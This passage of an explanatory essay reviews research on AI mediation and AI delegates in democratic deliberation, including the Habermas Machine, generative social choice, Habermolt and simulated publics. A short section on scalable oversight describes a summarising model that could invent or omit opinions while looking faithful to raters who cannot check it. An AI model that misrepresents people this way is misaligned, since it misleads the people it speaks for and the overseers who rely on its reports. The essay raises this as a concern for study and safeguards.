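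That is a modest lead over amateurs, so it doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional mediator. The human statements also didn't go through a round of critiques. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who were not in the groups, judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. There was no significant difference in their ratings of whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The researchers still list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages in the article's summary, which seems to go further than this result.

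Critiques improved the statements. In three experiments with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it because they saw it last, after putting more work in, so the researchers ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

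### Who changed their minds

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger side. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points after people used the machine. It would have risen by the same amount if one group in five had gone from a three-to-two split to a four-to-one split and the others hadn't changed. In one of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Participants said they had moved closer to the group in 30 per cent of rounds and hadn't moved at all in 60 per cent.

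A comparison group of 372 people showed no such change, but they only read and rated one another's written opinions. Because they never talked, the comparison doesn't show that the machine reduces division more than a conversation would. Convergence also may not depend on AI, since a similar shift occurred in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

Minority opinions gained weight in the group statements after the critiques, but the statements stayed closer to the majority's view. The researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from no to yes, then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, matching their share. After the critiques, the weight was 0.36. If the minority's opinions sit at 0 on the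 line and the majority's at 1, the statement moved from 0.71 to 0.64.

Meanwhile, more people moved towards the majority than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. So minorities gained influence over the text while losing members to the other side. The measure records only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so it can't show whether the text kept a minority's particular reason, such as a wheelchair user's need for a ramp.

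The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, had selected them to match the UK population. They were the only participants chosen to be representative, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) mistakenly describes all 5,734 that way. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions, without expert evidence. Support rose from 60 to 75 per cent for reducing the prison population and from 39 to 51 per cent for easier entry for asylum seekers, but views on Brexit didn't change.

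The asylum result would matter in a real assembly, since it turned a minority into a majority. A political slant in the machine's wording could cause such a shift. The researchers tested whether groups moved towards yes when the statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test of this size could miss a modest effect.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

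People can endorse the same sentence because they interpret it differently. Nearly every resident would support "The shopping street should be safe, lively and open to everyone," including a driver who thinks it allows his van at noon and a parent who thinks it bans the van then. If people approve the Habermas Machine's statements for the same reason, they have only postponed their argument.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, found a way to test this. They measure ambiguity by asking a varied set of raters whether a statement permits or prohibits particular actions. For each action the score is

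d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

where x̄ is the average judgement on a scale from 0 (prohibits) to 1 (permits). If half the raters think "safe, lively and open" permits vans at noon and half think it prohibits them, the score is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1, the maximum. If everyone agrees that "vans only before 10 a.m." prohibits them, the score is 0. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over many such cases.

Researchers found no evidence that ambiguity helps people agree, though they had expected to. In the Habermas Machine's data, they looked at groups that started with at least one supporter and one opponent. The more ambiguous the statement, the fewer people strongly agreed with it. Responses shifted towards slight agreement or neutrality, while the amount of disagreement hardly changed. In four Polis consultations, including the one on Uber, ambiguous statements were no better than clear ones at winning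 support from both opinion groups.

So vagueness doesn't seem to explain why opponents accept the machine's statements. The evidence is indirect, because the ratings came from a language model. In the one comparison with human raters, on 20 policies about speech at American universities, the model's scores and the human scores had a correlation of only 0.48. One of the four researchers, Michiel Bakker, also helped to build the Habermas Machine. And the finding concerns the average statement, so any particular one may still hide a disagreement. A group can check its own statement with little effort by doing what the raters did. Before anyone announces an agreement, the members each write down whether the text allows vans at noon, a market on Sundays or parking for disabled drivers, and then compare answers.

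### The dispute over consensus

Other critics object to the aim itself. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but doubts the kind of agreement a consensus-generating machine can produce. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), part of his argument is that Habermas never proposed organising deliberation around consensus. Palomo Hernández objects that the machine gives humans a secondary role. They write opinions and rank drafts but don't have to answer each other's arguments. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, see a wider political danger in treating disagreement as a technical problem, because conflict between organised groups is part of how democracies change.

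The builders reply that common ground can be a text that records what the group agrees on and where it still differs, rather than a single view. That text then sets the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. People may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. Some tasks, such as writing a contract, a treaty or a jury's verdict, do require one text that everyone can sign.

This is a good reply for a machine that produces such texts. But the Habermas Machine was trained mainly on how strongly people endorsed statements, and people may endorse a clear account of a disagreement less strongly than a pleasant compromise. Organisers who want disagreements on the record would have to ask for them explicitly and check that the revised statement still includes them.

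Its users also never meet. Each person deals privately with the system, an arrangement mediators call caucusing. This gives shy participants as much space as confident ones, and people may be franker when nobody is watching. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view.

Participants lose the chance to build trust with the people they disagree with. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the experimental results but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. Tessler and colleagues agree that something may be missing, and think no one has yet shown whether people need trust to accept and carry out a proposal over time. That probably depends on the dispute. Neighbours can agree on hours for delivery vans without much trust. Dong and colleagues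 cite a 2025 project that used online dialogues and AI to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In that case, the participants' willingness to deal with one another afterwards may matter more than any text.

A group could discuss an issue first and ask AI for a draft statement afterwards. An automated moderator can manage speaking turns in a live video discussion, and participants on a Stanford platform that uses one rated their discussions about as highly as those with human moderators.

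### From five people to a thousand

The case for AI mediation depends on large groups, which the 2024 experiments didn't test. A human mediator can read five opinions as easily as the machine can, but a current language model can take in a thousand at once. However, Tessler and colleagues warn that a system that seeks everybody's endorsement in a large and varied group may produce short, bland statements.

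They also see a problem of scalable oversight, which in AI safety means supervising an AI system on tasks too big or difficult for a person to check directly. A thousand opinions of 65 words each come to 65,000 words, which would take more than four hours to read. Few people would read that much to check one paragraph, so they might not notice if the model had invented an opinion or left one out. Training the model on people's ratings can make this worse, because people who can't check the statements reward the ones that look faithful, whether or not they are.

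The researchers propose merging opinions in layers. A thousand residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine drafts a statement of common ground for each table. It then merges these statements in ten clusters of ten, and finally merges the ten results into one. Each of the 111 merges has ten inputs, so a person can check one in about five minutes. A resident can also follow her own view through the layers and see where it was dropped. Other AI systems could help by criticising drafts. In a 2022 study the researchers cite, such help enabled people to find more flaws in summaries.

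Layering can let a minority overrule the majority. If each layer decides by simple majority, six of the ten people at a table can decide its position, six of the ten tables can decide a cluster's, and six of the ten clusters can decide the result. In the worst case, 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people prevail over the other 784. The Habermas Machine uses rankings and drafts compromises, so this example illustrates the risk of layering but doesn't measure how the system performs. Still, the proportional treatment of minorities in groups of five may not survive three rounds of merging, because the later rounds work from texts that are already compromises.

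The worst case also depends on how people are seated. To win, the 216 have to fill six seats at each of 36 particular tables. If a lottery assigns the seats, only about one table in the hall will have six or more of the 216. An organiser who seats people by neighbourhood or opinion could create such tables, by accident or on purpose, as someone who draws electoral districts can. A public lottery is therefore an important safeguard.

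A lottery works less well for small minorities because it scatters them across the tables. Merging can then lose their point, just as summarising comments in batches can. If each merge keeps the point nine times out of ten, it survives three merges and reaches the final text 73 per cent of the time. A separate record of the points dropped in each merge would help, because the residents could vote at the end on whether to restore them.

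Layers reduce how much anyone has to check, but every participant still has to write, rank and criticise. *Habermolt* (2026) uses the same method but gives that work to AI representatives.

### Several statements instead of one

A single text may also be the wrong thing to aim for. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to produce a slate, a short list of statements that each express a whole viewpoint. They wanted whole viewpoints because, if people could be represented by a bit of every statement, the slate would tend to fill up with vague, inoffensive ones.

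With n participants and k statements, the procedure matches each statement to n/k people, up to rounding. For any rating θ, if at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at θ or higher, the procedure guarantees that at least one of them is matched to a statement he or she rates at θ or higher. So with 100 people and five statements, a group of 20 who share a view can't be ignored. The group's other members may still be matched to statements they rate below θ, so this is weaker than guaranteeing every group its own statement.

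To choose five statements for 100 people, the model first searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. The procedure adds it to the slate, sets aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeats the search with the remaining 80.

To see why this works, suppose that all 20 members of a group would rate some statement at θ or higher, and consider the first round in which the procedure sets any of them aside. All 20 are still present when that round starts, so the model could offer their statement. The statement it chooses must therefore have a 20th-highest rating of at least θ. This means that everyone set aside in that round, including at least one member of the group, rates the chosen statement at θ or higher.

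The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating perfectly and finds the best of all possible statements, which no model does. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee for a model whose answers are only approximately accurate.

Fish and colleagues prove that no procedure can give the guarantee for every possible population if the model can only read groups somewhat smaller than n/k. Their proof uses contrived populations in which every small set of people has a favourite statement that nobody else likes. Where opinions have more structure, the model can work from random samples whose size doesn't depend on how many people take part, so the method could in principle serve a whole country. But the sample size in the proof grows with the fourth power of the number of statements, so a slate twice as long needs samples about 16 times as large.

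Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 Americans and used GPT-4o to predict how people would rate statements on a seven-point scale. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average and put pairs of ratings in the right order 87 per cent of the time. The procedure produced five statements, which a new sample of 100 Americans rated. The researchers then matched each statement to 20 people, and 84 of the 100 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person rated the match below "well".

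That is a striking result on such a divisive subject, though it comes from one topic and one small sample. It also measures something different from the Habermas Machine's 56 per cent, because people judged a statement matched to them and didn't have to accept one that suited their opponents. A slate of five statements guarantees representation only for views shared by at least a fifth of the participants. The slate would need 50 statements to guarantee it for a minority of 2 per cent.

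A council that receives a slate of five statements about the shopping street still has to make one rule. It could publish the slate before asking a mediator, human or AI, for a compromise. Residents could then compare the compromise with the five statements and see what each side had given up.

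## How AI delegates speak for people who are absent

AI delegates could take over the work that AI mediation still leaves to people. In 2018, César Hidalgo proposed an augmented democracy in which every citizen would have a delegate, also called a digital twin, because people have too little time and attention to decide everything themselves. In his TED talk, *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he said that the House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills during the 114th US Congress and the Senate more than 3,000. A Congress lasts two years, so a citizen voting on all of them would face about 87 a week.

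Making it easier to vote doesn't solve this problem. Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy* cites Decide Madrid, which let residents decide how to spend €30 million in a single round. Madrid has millions of inhabitants, but few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. Chile's Senador Virtual let the public vote on simple questions about Senate bills for more than a decade, but each received only a few thousand votes. The proposal to give mutual-fund investors AI delegates is a response to the same kind of apathy.

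The twin Hidalgo proposes would predict how its user would vote on a bill. The user could answer questionnaires, give it data on what she reads and buys, and correct its mistakes. She would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and keep her own data store, so that no single company held everyone's data. Only she would see her twin's votes, but the system would publish the estimated support for each bill.

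Hidalgo wants these systems to be unofficial and non-binding, at least while people learn what the systems can do. He compares the design to a dial that could be set to send the twins one decision in a million, or most decisions. When he wrote, he thought the technology wasn't ready, and complained that Alexa couldn't understand his song requests in Spanish. Language models can now read a bill and interview a citizen about it, but they may still be poor at representing her views.

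### What makes a delegate faithful

Accuracy comes first, according to Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*. A delegate can't extend a citizen's participation unless it represents her preferences well enough. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, give this idea an exact meaning. A delegate is faithful if the group reaches the outcome that the person's own participation would have produced. They measure any shortfall by how much the participants value the two outcomes:

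gap = | E[value of the outcome if people take part] − E[value of the outcome if delegates take part] |

E stands for an average over many runs, because a language model may write a different statement each time. The full measure is the largest gap across all the decision procedures considered, so a delegate that fails under any one of them doesn't pass.

Jarrett and colleagues considered a simpler standard, that a delegate should say exactly what the person would have said. They think this is too strict, because a delegate can use different words and still lead the group to the same result. The standard is also too lenient if remarks are checked one at a time, because small errors can build up. A slightly wrong opinion changes the first draft, and everybody else then criticises a different text.

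Judging delegates by outcomes has a weakness too, because a bad delegate can pass if the vote of the person it stands for would not have changed the result. Suppose 1,000 people would vote 600 to 400 for a proposal. Any one delegate could vote the wrong way without changing the result, but its owner would still be misrepresented. If the delegates of 101 supporters made the same mistake, the proposal would lose 499 to 501. A good test therefore has to replace many people at once and also count the individual errors.

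Jarrett and colleagues took 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine's data and had delegates write the critiques in place of the participants. When an untrained delegate replaced one person, the final statement changed little according to a language model's comparison, probably because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. A second model still predicted that the replaced person would like the result less. Delegates trained on other participants' critiques did much better, and predicted approval fell little or not at all even when these delegates replaced the whole group.

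These delegates' task was fairly easy, since each was given the opinion its person had just written on the same question. No human judged the results. Jarrett and colleagues intend such delegates for simulation and say they do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

### Her present view or her better-informed view

Taking part can change a person's mind, so this standard raises the same conflict between present and better-informed views as the shareholder proposal. In a plain vote, the delegate only has to express the view the person already holds, but in a discussion, sticking to that view can lead the group to a different outcome than if the person had taken part.

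Suppose a resident opposes closing the shopping street at weekends because she thinks the disabled parking would go. At a meeting, she would have learnt that the parking stays and voted for the closure. An AI delegate that copies her current view would vote against it, and she would recognise that vote as her own. A delegate that predicts her better-informed view would vote for it, as she would have done at the meeting.

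Researchers can check a delegate that predicts a person's current views by asking her. To check one that predicts what she would think after a discussion, people have to actually hold the discussion. Researchers could have delegates predict the final votes of a citizens' assembly's members before it meets, then compare the predictions with the actual votes. They should also compare them with the guess that nobody will change their mind, because a delegate that can't beat this guess should not depart from what people say they want.

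Even a successful test wouldn't settle who decides what counts as better informed. A developer who supplied only the arguments for closing the street could turn many opponents into predicted supporters. It would be safer for the delegate to vote according to the resident's current view and tell her about the parking, so she can change the vote herself.

### Habermolt

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built a public platform on which AI delegates deliberate, and report on it in *Habermolt* with Michiel Bakker, of the Habermas Machine team, and two other colleagues. A delegate on the platform works in five steps:

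1. Interview: it asks the user about her views, either in general or on one topic.
2. Memory: it writes down what it considers worth keeping, in a text that it uses in every deliberation.
3. Opinion: on a schedule the user sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those on which it judges that it knows enough, and writes a short opinion for her.
4. Ranking: it ranks the statements that delegates have proposed and may add one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winner.
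5. Correction: the user can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement her delegate wrote, and the platform then recalculates the result.

A user who relies on the schedule may not know about most of the deliberations her delegate joins. If somebody proposes a new statement after the delegate has ranked the others, the platform puts it in the middle of the ranking until the delegate looks again. Meanwhile, the count includes a preference that neither the user nor her delegate has expressed.

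An AI delegate has a good deal of influence from the first step, because its opening question can affect which view a person expresses. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent first asked how worried she is about children's mental health will lean towards a ban, but she may lean against it if first asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The delegate also decides which of her answers to remember and how to interpret the vague ones.

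By May 2026 the platform had held 140 deliberations, in which 159 delegates contributed 2,404 opinions, about 15 each. To measure how much the opinions differed, the researchers used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Two texts with similar content score closer to 1.

| How the delegate produced the opinion | Average similarity to others in the same deliberation | Opinions |
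|---|---|---|
| On its own, from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| As a delegate that the user ran outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Opinions that delegates wrote on their own were more alike than those that followed a topic interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions in one deliberation began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of those delegates had a substantial memory of their user. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive, and were slightly correlated with less distinctive ones.

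These figures are suggestive at best. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the interviewed users had chosen to take part in that deliberation, so they may have had stronger or more unusual views. Their topics may also have differed. The comparison doesn't include users' own judgements of whether their delegates represented them accurately. Some delegates may have given similar opinions because their users agreed, but agreement is unlikely to explain the identical openings. The delegates that ran outside the platform were just as alike, even though they could use other models, so the problem probably isn't confined to one model.

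Users could have corrected their delegates, but of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through a delegate on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. The rest may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the result changes nothing. The platform sends each user a weekly email about the action by her delegate that is most likely to misrepresent her, but an active delegate may have taken a dozen others that week.

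A low revision rate therefore shows little about accuracy. The housing office's test with planted errors would show more, if users agreed to it in advance. If they catch 9 out of 10 planted false opinions, their silence about the other opinions is evidence that those are accurate.

Correcting a delegate's memory also doesn't change the opinions it has already given. If a delegate has told 40 deliberations that its user opposes all limits on cars, and she corrects its memory, it will represent her properly in the next one, but the 40 earlier opinions remain until she finds and edits each of them. The platform can't tell whether she is correcting a mistake or has changed her mind. A mistake should be removed from the old deliberations, but an opinion she held at the time may not need to be.

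The statements that won were popular with the delegates but vague. The researchers ran ten ways of producing a statement on the same ten deliberations and used two language models to judge the results. The platform's own method did best at representing the delegates, but the judges scored it only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for giving a policymaker something to act on. A single model instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges' results differed sharply on whether its statement represented the delegates. It beat an ordinary AI summary in 26 per cent of comparisons with one judge and 87 per cent with the other, and only the delegates' owners could say which judge was right.

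### Which delegates get their way

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, ran much larger tests at Google DeepMind, mostly with simulated people. In the first, delegates met in groups of five to write rules for swarms of AI agents, and agreed so readily that all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point. Of the resulting sets of rules, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action, but only 35 protected an agent that reports a problem. The rule a simulated person most wanted appeared in their own group's set 90 per cent of the time and in another group's 69 per cent of the time, so many groups probably wrote much the same rules. However, models played every part, and real people might have been harder to please.

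To force some disagreement, the researchers then gave each group a budget to divide among four priorities. They scored how close the group's budget came to the one that each simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the percentage the person would give to priority i, and gᵢ is the percentage the group gives it. Suppose the topic is privacy and the group settles on an equal split.

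| Priority | Person's budget | Group's budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before companies use personal data | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Limits on government surveillance | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Less use of personal data | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Ownership of one's own data | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Sum of the differences | | | 40 |

Half of 40 is 20, so the similarity is 80. The formula halves the sum because any money moved from one priority to another appears in it twice. A score of 80 means that a fifth of the money goes somewhere the person wouldn't have put it. Even a group that split the money equally without hearing from her would get the same score.

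In 5,947 simulated deliberations, the researchers varied the delegates' instructions, speaking order and underlying models. Delegates got budgets closer to what their person wanted when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, when they stated percentages, and when they spoke later. Delegates running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Telling delegates to argue with logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference, and exaggerated percentages worked less well than honest ones.

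Anthis and colleagues repeated the experiment with five of Google's models and found the same pattern. In that version, a person's budget had an average similarity of 75.0 to the budgets of groups where they had a delegate and 68.8 to those of groups where they did not, so having a delegate raised the similarity by about 6.2 points. The effects of the instructions look larger when compared with this difference.

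| Change | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words in each message | 0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.34 |
| Stating the preferred percentages | 2.45 |
| Speaking one place later | 0.44 |

If the effect of length is steady, going from 5 words a message to 100 adds 9.5 × 0.36, or about 3.4 points. That is more than half the benefit of having a delegate. People who know how to instruct an AI system would therefore gain more from a delegate, even if everyone had the same right to one. If everyone learnt to instruct their delegates to write longer messages, the advantage would largely cancel out, and the discussions would get longer and less friendly.

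Organisers can remove some of these advantages. They can set the same word limit for every delegate, randomise the speaking order and tell all the delegates which figures to state. They could also run every delegate on the same model, but then everyone would depend on one provider, and its defaults would affect them all.

### What people thought of their delegates

The third experiment involved 746 Americans, recruited to match the country by age, sex, ethnicity and party. Each of them tried three ways of making a budget for AI policy, in random order and on topics picked at random:

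- Direct discussion: the participant discussed the budget with four AI agents, each playing an imaginary person.
- Delegate: an agent interviewed the participant, then represented him or her in a discussion with other agents.
- Single AI: one system interviewed the participant, combined the answers with four invented interviews and wrote the budget itself.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI. On this scale, the delegate closed just over half the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. The study's headline figure of 68 per cent matches the results of a longer satisfaction questionnaire. Fairness ratings didn't differ significantly between the delegate and direct discussion.

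In "direct discussion", each participant was the only human in a group of bots, so the 7.6 doesn't estimate how satisfied people would be after talking to their neighbours. One participant found it hard to keep up with the bots. When the researchers asked people to imagine a discussion with other humans, they split evenly over whether they would prefer it to a delegate. The budgets also had no consequences. People who join paid online studies are probably more comfortable with software than those who don't, which matters because participants with more AI experience were more satisfied with all three methods.

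Participants generally thought their delegate had represented them accurately. But accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and having a delegate speak for them. People seem to want something from a discussion that even a perfectly accurate delegate wouldn't give them. Some complained that they had no agency after a short interview, and one felt the delegate had been "steamrolled". Those whose delegates argued more stubbornly were happier with delegation, so a company that wanted satisfied users would have a reason to build stubborn delegates.

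Participants also changed their own budgets, by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the delegate's discussion. Some of this change may be noise, because people seldom give the same numbers twice. But if some of it reflects real changes of mind, a delegate may no longer match the person's views by the end of the discussion.

### When nobody writes or corrects the answers

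A simulated public consists of model-generated answers used in place of real people's answers. Two proposals in *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?*, a public consultation by the Canton of Geneva, show how close this is to delegation. In the first, a digital twin would tell its citizen how it plans to vote and why, so that she can correct it, and then vote for her. In the second, political leaders would consult everybody's twins whenever they wanted to test an idea, such as a new building project. The consultation presents this as a way to save time in making laws. The same software would serve both proposals, but in the second the leaders ask the questions and the citizen may never learn what her twin answered.

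The early evidence for such simulations came from Brazil. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers had made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. They trained language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices. The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and several others about 70 per cent, while random guessing would be right half the time. The models also tended to predict better than a simple rule that assumes every voter prefers the proposals of the candidate on their political side.

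These were small models by today's standards, and newer ones may do better. The result also tells us less about delegates because the models knew a person's age, sex, education, home and political leaning, but had never seen that person's own choices. Two people with the same details would get the same prediction, so the predictions described groups more than they represented individuals. But when the researchers combined the answers of a random sample of participants with the model's predictions, they estimated the overall preferences of all 267 better than they could from the sample alone.

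Accuracy also differed between groups. All six main models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. This held even after Gudiño and colleagues trained the models on equal numbers from each group. Unequal errors can do more damage than low average accuracy. Suppose 550 of 1,000 residents support a proposal. If a model is right about 77 per cent of both supporters and opponents, it will predict about 527 supporters, and the proposal still passes. If it is right about 70 per cent of supporters and 80 per cent of opponents, it will count 385 supporters correctly and 90 opponents as supporters. That makes 475, so the proposal fails, even though average accuracy is less than three points lower.

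More recent systems give models far more information. In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewer talked to 90 Americans about their lives and about two policies, a minimum wage of $30 an hour and preference for domestic job applicants. A model then read the transcripts and predicted each person's positions with 82 per cent accuracy. That is respectable, but the interviewees had just discussed those same policies. The figure is also hard to judge without knowing how one-sided the answers were. If 80 of the 90 opposed the $30 wage, a program that always guessed "oppose" would be right 89 per cent of the time on that question.

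A simulation can also represent an organisation. Gudiño-Rosero has built models of Swiss political parties from the speeches and votes of their members of parliament, and examines whether they capture more of a party's internal differences than its official statements do. Such models could show voters disagreements that party leaders would rather play down. However, no single member can confirm that a model represents the whole party correctly, as a citizen can for a simulation of herself.

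### What a simulation would need before it informs policy

Most simulations of the public can't be tested as forecasts usually are, by comparing predictions with what happens. If a model predicts how tenants will respond to a new housing benefit, researchers can check the prediction only if the government introduces the benefit. Even then, nobody sees what the tenants would have done without it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) therefore sets three conditions for letting simulations influence decisions.

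First, governments shouldn't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral findings. Language models tend to stereotype these groups, and historical records are a poor check because past discrimination shaped them. Once a simulation enters the official file, later models may be tested against it, so an error can become the standard of accuracy. Second, the people concerned should help choose the scenarios, test the model and interpret the results. Third, the record should name who made each choice, someone other than the commissioning body should test the simulation, and those affected should be able to contest both its results and its use.

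Luo and colleagues also worry that accurate models could be misused. A model that predicts how immigrants respond to different policies could help a government design better services or plan deportations. Testing can't remove this danger, because better predictions would help with both.

The objection to these conditions is that they add work. Simulation is attractive because nobody has to ask people anything, and the second condition requires asking them. A department that has already brought tenants together to design the scenarios could ask them what they think of the benefit. The conditions would therefore rule out many uses of simulation, which seems right when the question is what people want. Simulation makes more sense for questions that people can't answer about themselves, such as how a crowd will move when an exit is blocked.

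Emergency officials who worked with researchers on such simulations made a similar distinction. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) reports that one official corrected the researchers' assumption that the tool would inform policy. The policy, to protect life, was already settled, and the simulation helped improve the procedures for carrying it out.

Some absent parties, such as future generations and nature, can never be consulted. Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) suggest in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* that AI could give them a voice. They separate the right to voice, which lets a system offer analysis and proposals, from the right to decide, which lets it vote or allocate money. A system on a wildlife board could have both. They see promise in this but warn that giving AI decision rights raises difficult questions of responsibility.

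The case for giving future people a voice is fairly strong, because boards forget people who haven't been born. However, Jarrett and colleagues' standard doesn't work here, since there is no participation to compare the system with. Somebody alive has to decide whether future people would rather inherit a forest or a railway. A named human guardian who uses AI to prepare the case would give the board the same information as an AI delegate would, and other members could ask her to explain her choice.

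### What is lost, and whether no voice is worse

People who send a delegate miss the practice in listening, arguing and compromising that they would get from deliberating themselves. Low and Duys accept that these skills may decay, and consider this part of the most fundamental challenge to their project. Hidalgo answers that the twins' votes could start debates among people, for instance about why a "congress of avatars" had rejected a bill. But that would help only if people joined the debates, and he proposed twins because so few people participate.

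People could also use AI to practise deliberation. In *Agora*, users draft a policy, see how many of the 90 simulated interviewees would support it, and listen to recordings of the real people explaining their views. The exercise leaves the thinking to the user. In an experiment with 44 students, those who could hear the recordings reported understanding other perspectives better than those who saw only the predicted support. They also wrote statements that acknowledged more viewpoints. The study was small and relied partly on self-reports.

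A delegate also lacks some of the authority a person has when she speaks for herself. Even a friend who can predict exactly how someone would vote has no right to fill in her ballot. Low and Duys agree that a prediction does little to create a mandate. A user who switches on a delegate gives it some authority, but not much if she doesn't know which discussions it joins, and even less if she never sees what it says.

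One argument for AI delegates is that people are already absent from many collective decisions. When a tenants' committee agrees to a rent increase or an online community rewrites its rules, most of those affected have no say. A delegate that is right four times out of five might seem better than nothing. On this view, delegates could also open discussions that are too expensive to hold with everyone present.

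This reply is persuasive when a delegate only adds information. If a committee can read what 180 absent tenants would probably say, it may notice a problem with the lift that affects none of its members. The tenants lose little if some of the predicted opinions are wrong, as long as the committee knows how it got them.

If AI delegates can vote, having one is not necessarily better than having no representation. Suppose a building has 200 tenants, and the 20 who attend a meeting vote 12 to 8 against a rent increase. The other 180 send delegates. Sixty of these delegates have accurate information about their tenants' views, and they vote 36 to 24 against. The remaining 120 have no relevant information, so they vote according to the model's default answer, which happens to favour the increase, and it passes by 152 to 48.

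| Votes | For the increase | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants at the meeting | 8 | 12 |
| Delegates that know their tenant's view | 24 | 36 |
| Delegates that guess | 120 | 0 |
| Total | 152 | 48 |

Sixty per cent of the tenants with a known view oppose the increase, but it passes by more than three to one. If the 120 delegates had abstained, it would have failed by 48 votes to 32. The absent tenants are worse off than if nobody had spoken for them, and the 20 who came have lost their influence. Low and Duys want delegates to learn to recognise when they are guessing. Until they can do this reliably, a delegate should abstain unless its user has answered questions on that topic.

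There are also usually other ways to hear from absent people. The tenants could vote by post, authorise a neighbour to act for them, or meet when people with evening jobs can come. A committee that has tried none of these can't claim that machines are the only way to hear from the rest. A non-binding delegate is easier to justify where such methods have failed or there are too many decisions for anyone to follow.

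An organiser who uses delegates can test them against Jarrett and colleagues' standard. For example, the organiser could choose 50 people by lottery from 1,000 who have delegates, and pay them to take part in person. Beforehand, each delegate records what it predicts its person will say and how they will vote. If 5 of the 50 delegates get the vote wrong, the error rate among all 1,000 is probably between 3 and 22 per cent. If there are enough errors that they could change the result, the organiser has to throw out the delegates' votes and ask the other 950 people.

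## Who decides and who answers for the decision

Accepting or rejecting the delegates' votes is itself a decision. An AI system's output changes people's rights only if someone with legal power adopts it or has arranged for software to act on it automatically.

The output may pass through many people before it affects anyone. In the town with the disputed shopping street, a model produces a report that most residents want it closed at weekends. A transport officer turns the report into a recommendation, a committee discusses it, the council votes, and a senior official signs the traffic order. One Saturday a camera photographs a van on the street, and the driver is fined. If the model misread the comments, the driver is paying for a mistake made several steps earlier.

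Everyone in this chain has a partial excuse. The officer relied on the software, the councillors relied on the officer, and the official had to carry out the vote. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. AI makes the chain longer by adding developers and suppliers who may never have heard of the town.

Many recommendations are never put to a vote. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering the public's views on how AI should behave, but the teams' role was purely advisory and OpenAI kept the power to decide. The Odyssean Institute, which designs its own process for citizen deliberation, criticises this arrangement. The criticism is fair, though the arrangement at least makes clear who is responsible. Responsibility is harder to establish when an authority adopts a recommendation and tells those who lose out that it only followed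 the public's views or the software's output.

### Four conditions of human responsibility

Human responsibility means that identifiable people make a decision, understand it well enough to refuse it, and answer for it. This takes four conditions:

1. A named decision-maker: the people affected can find out who made the decision.
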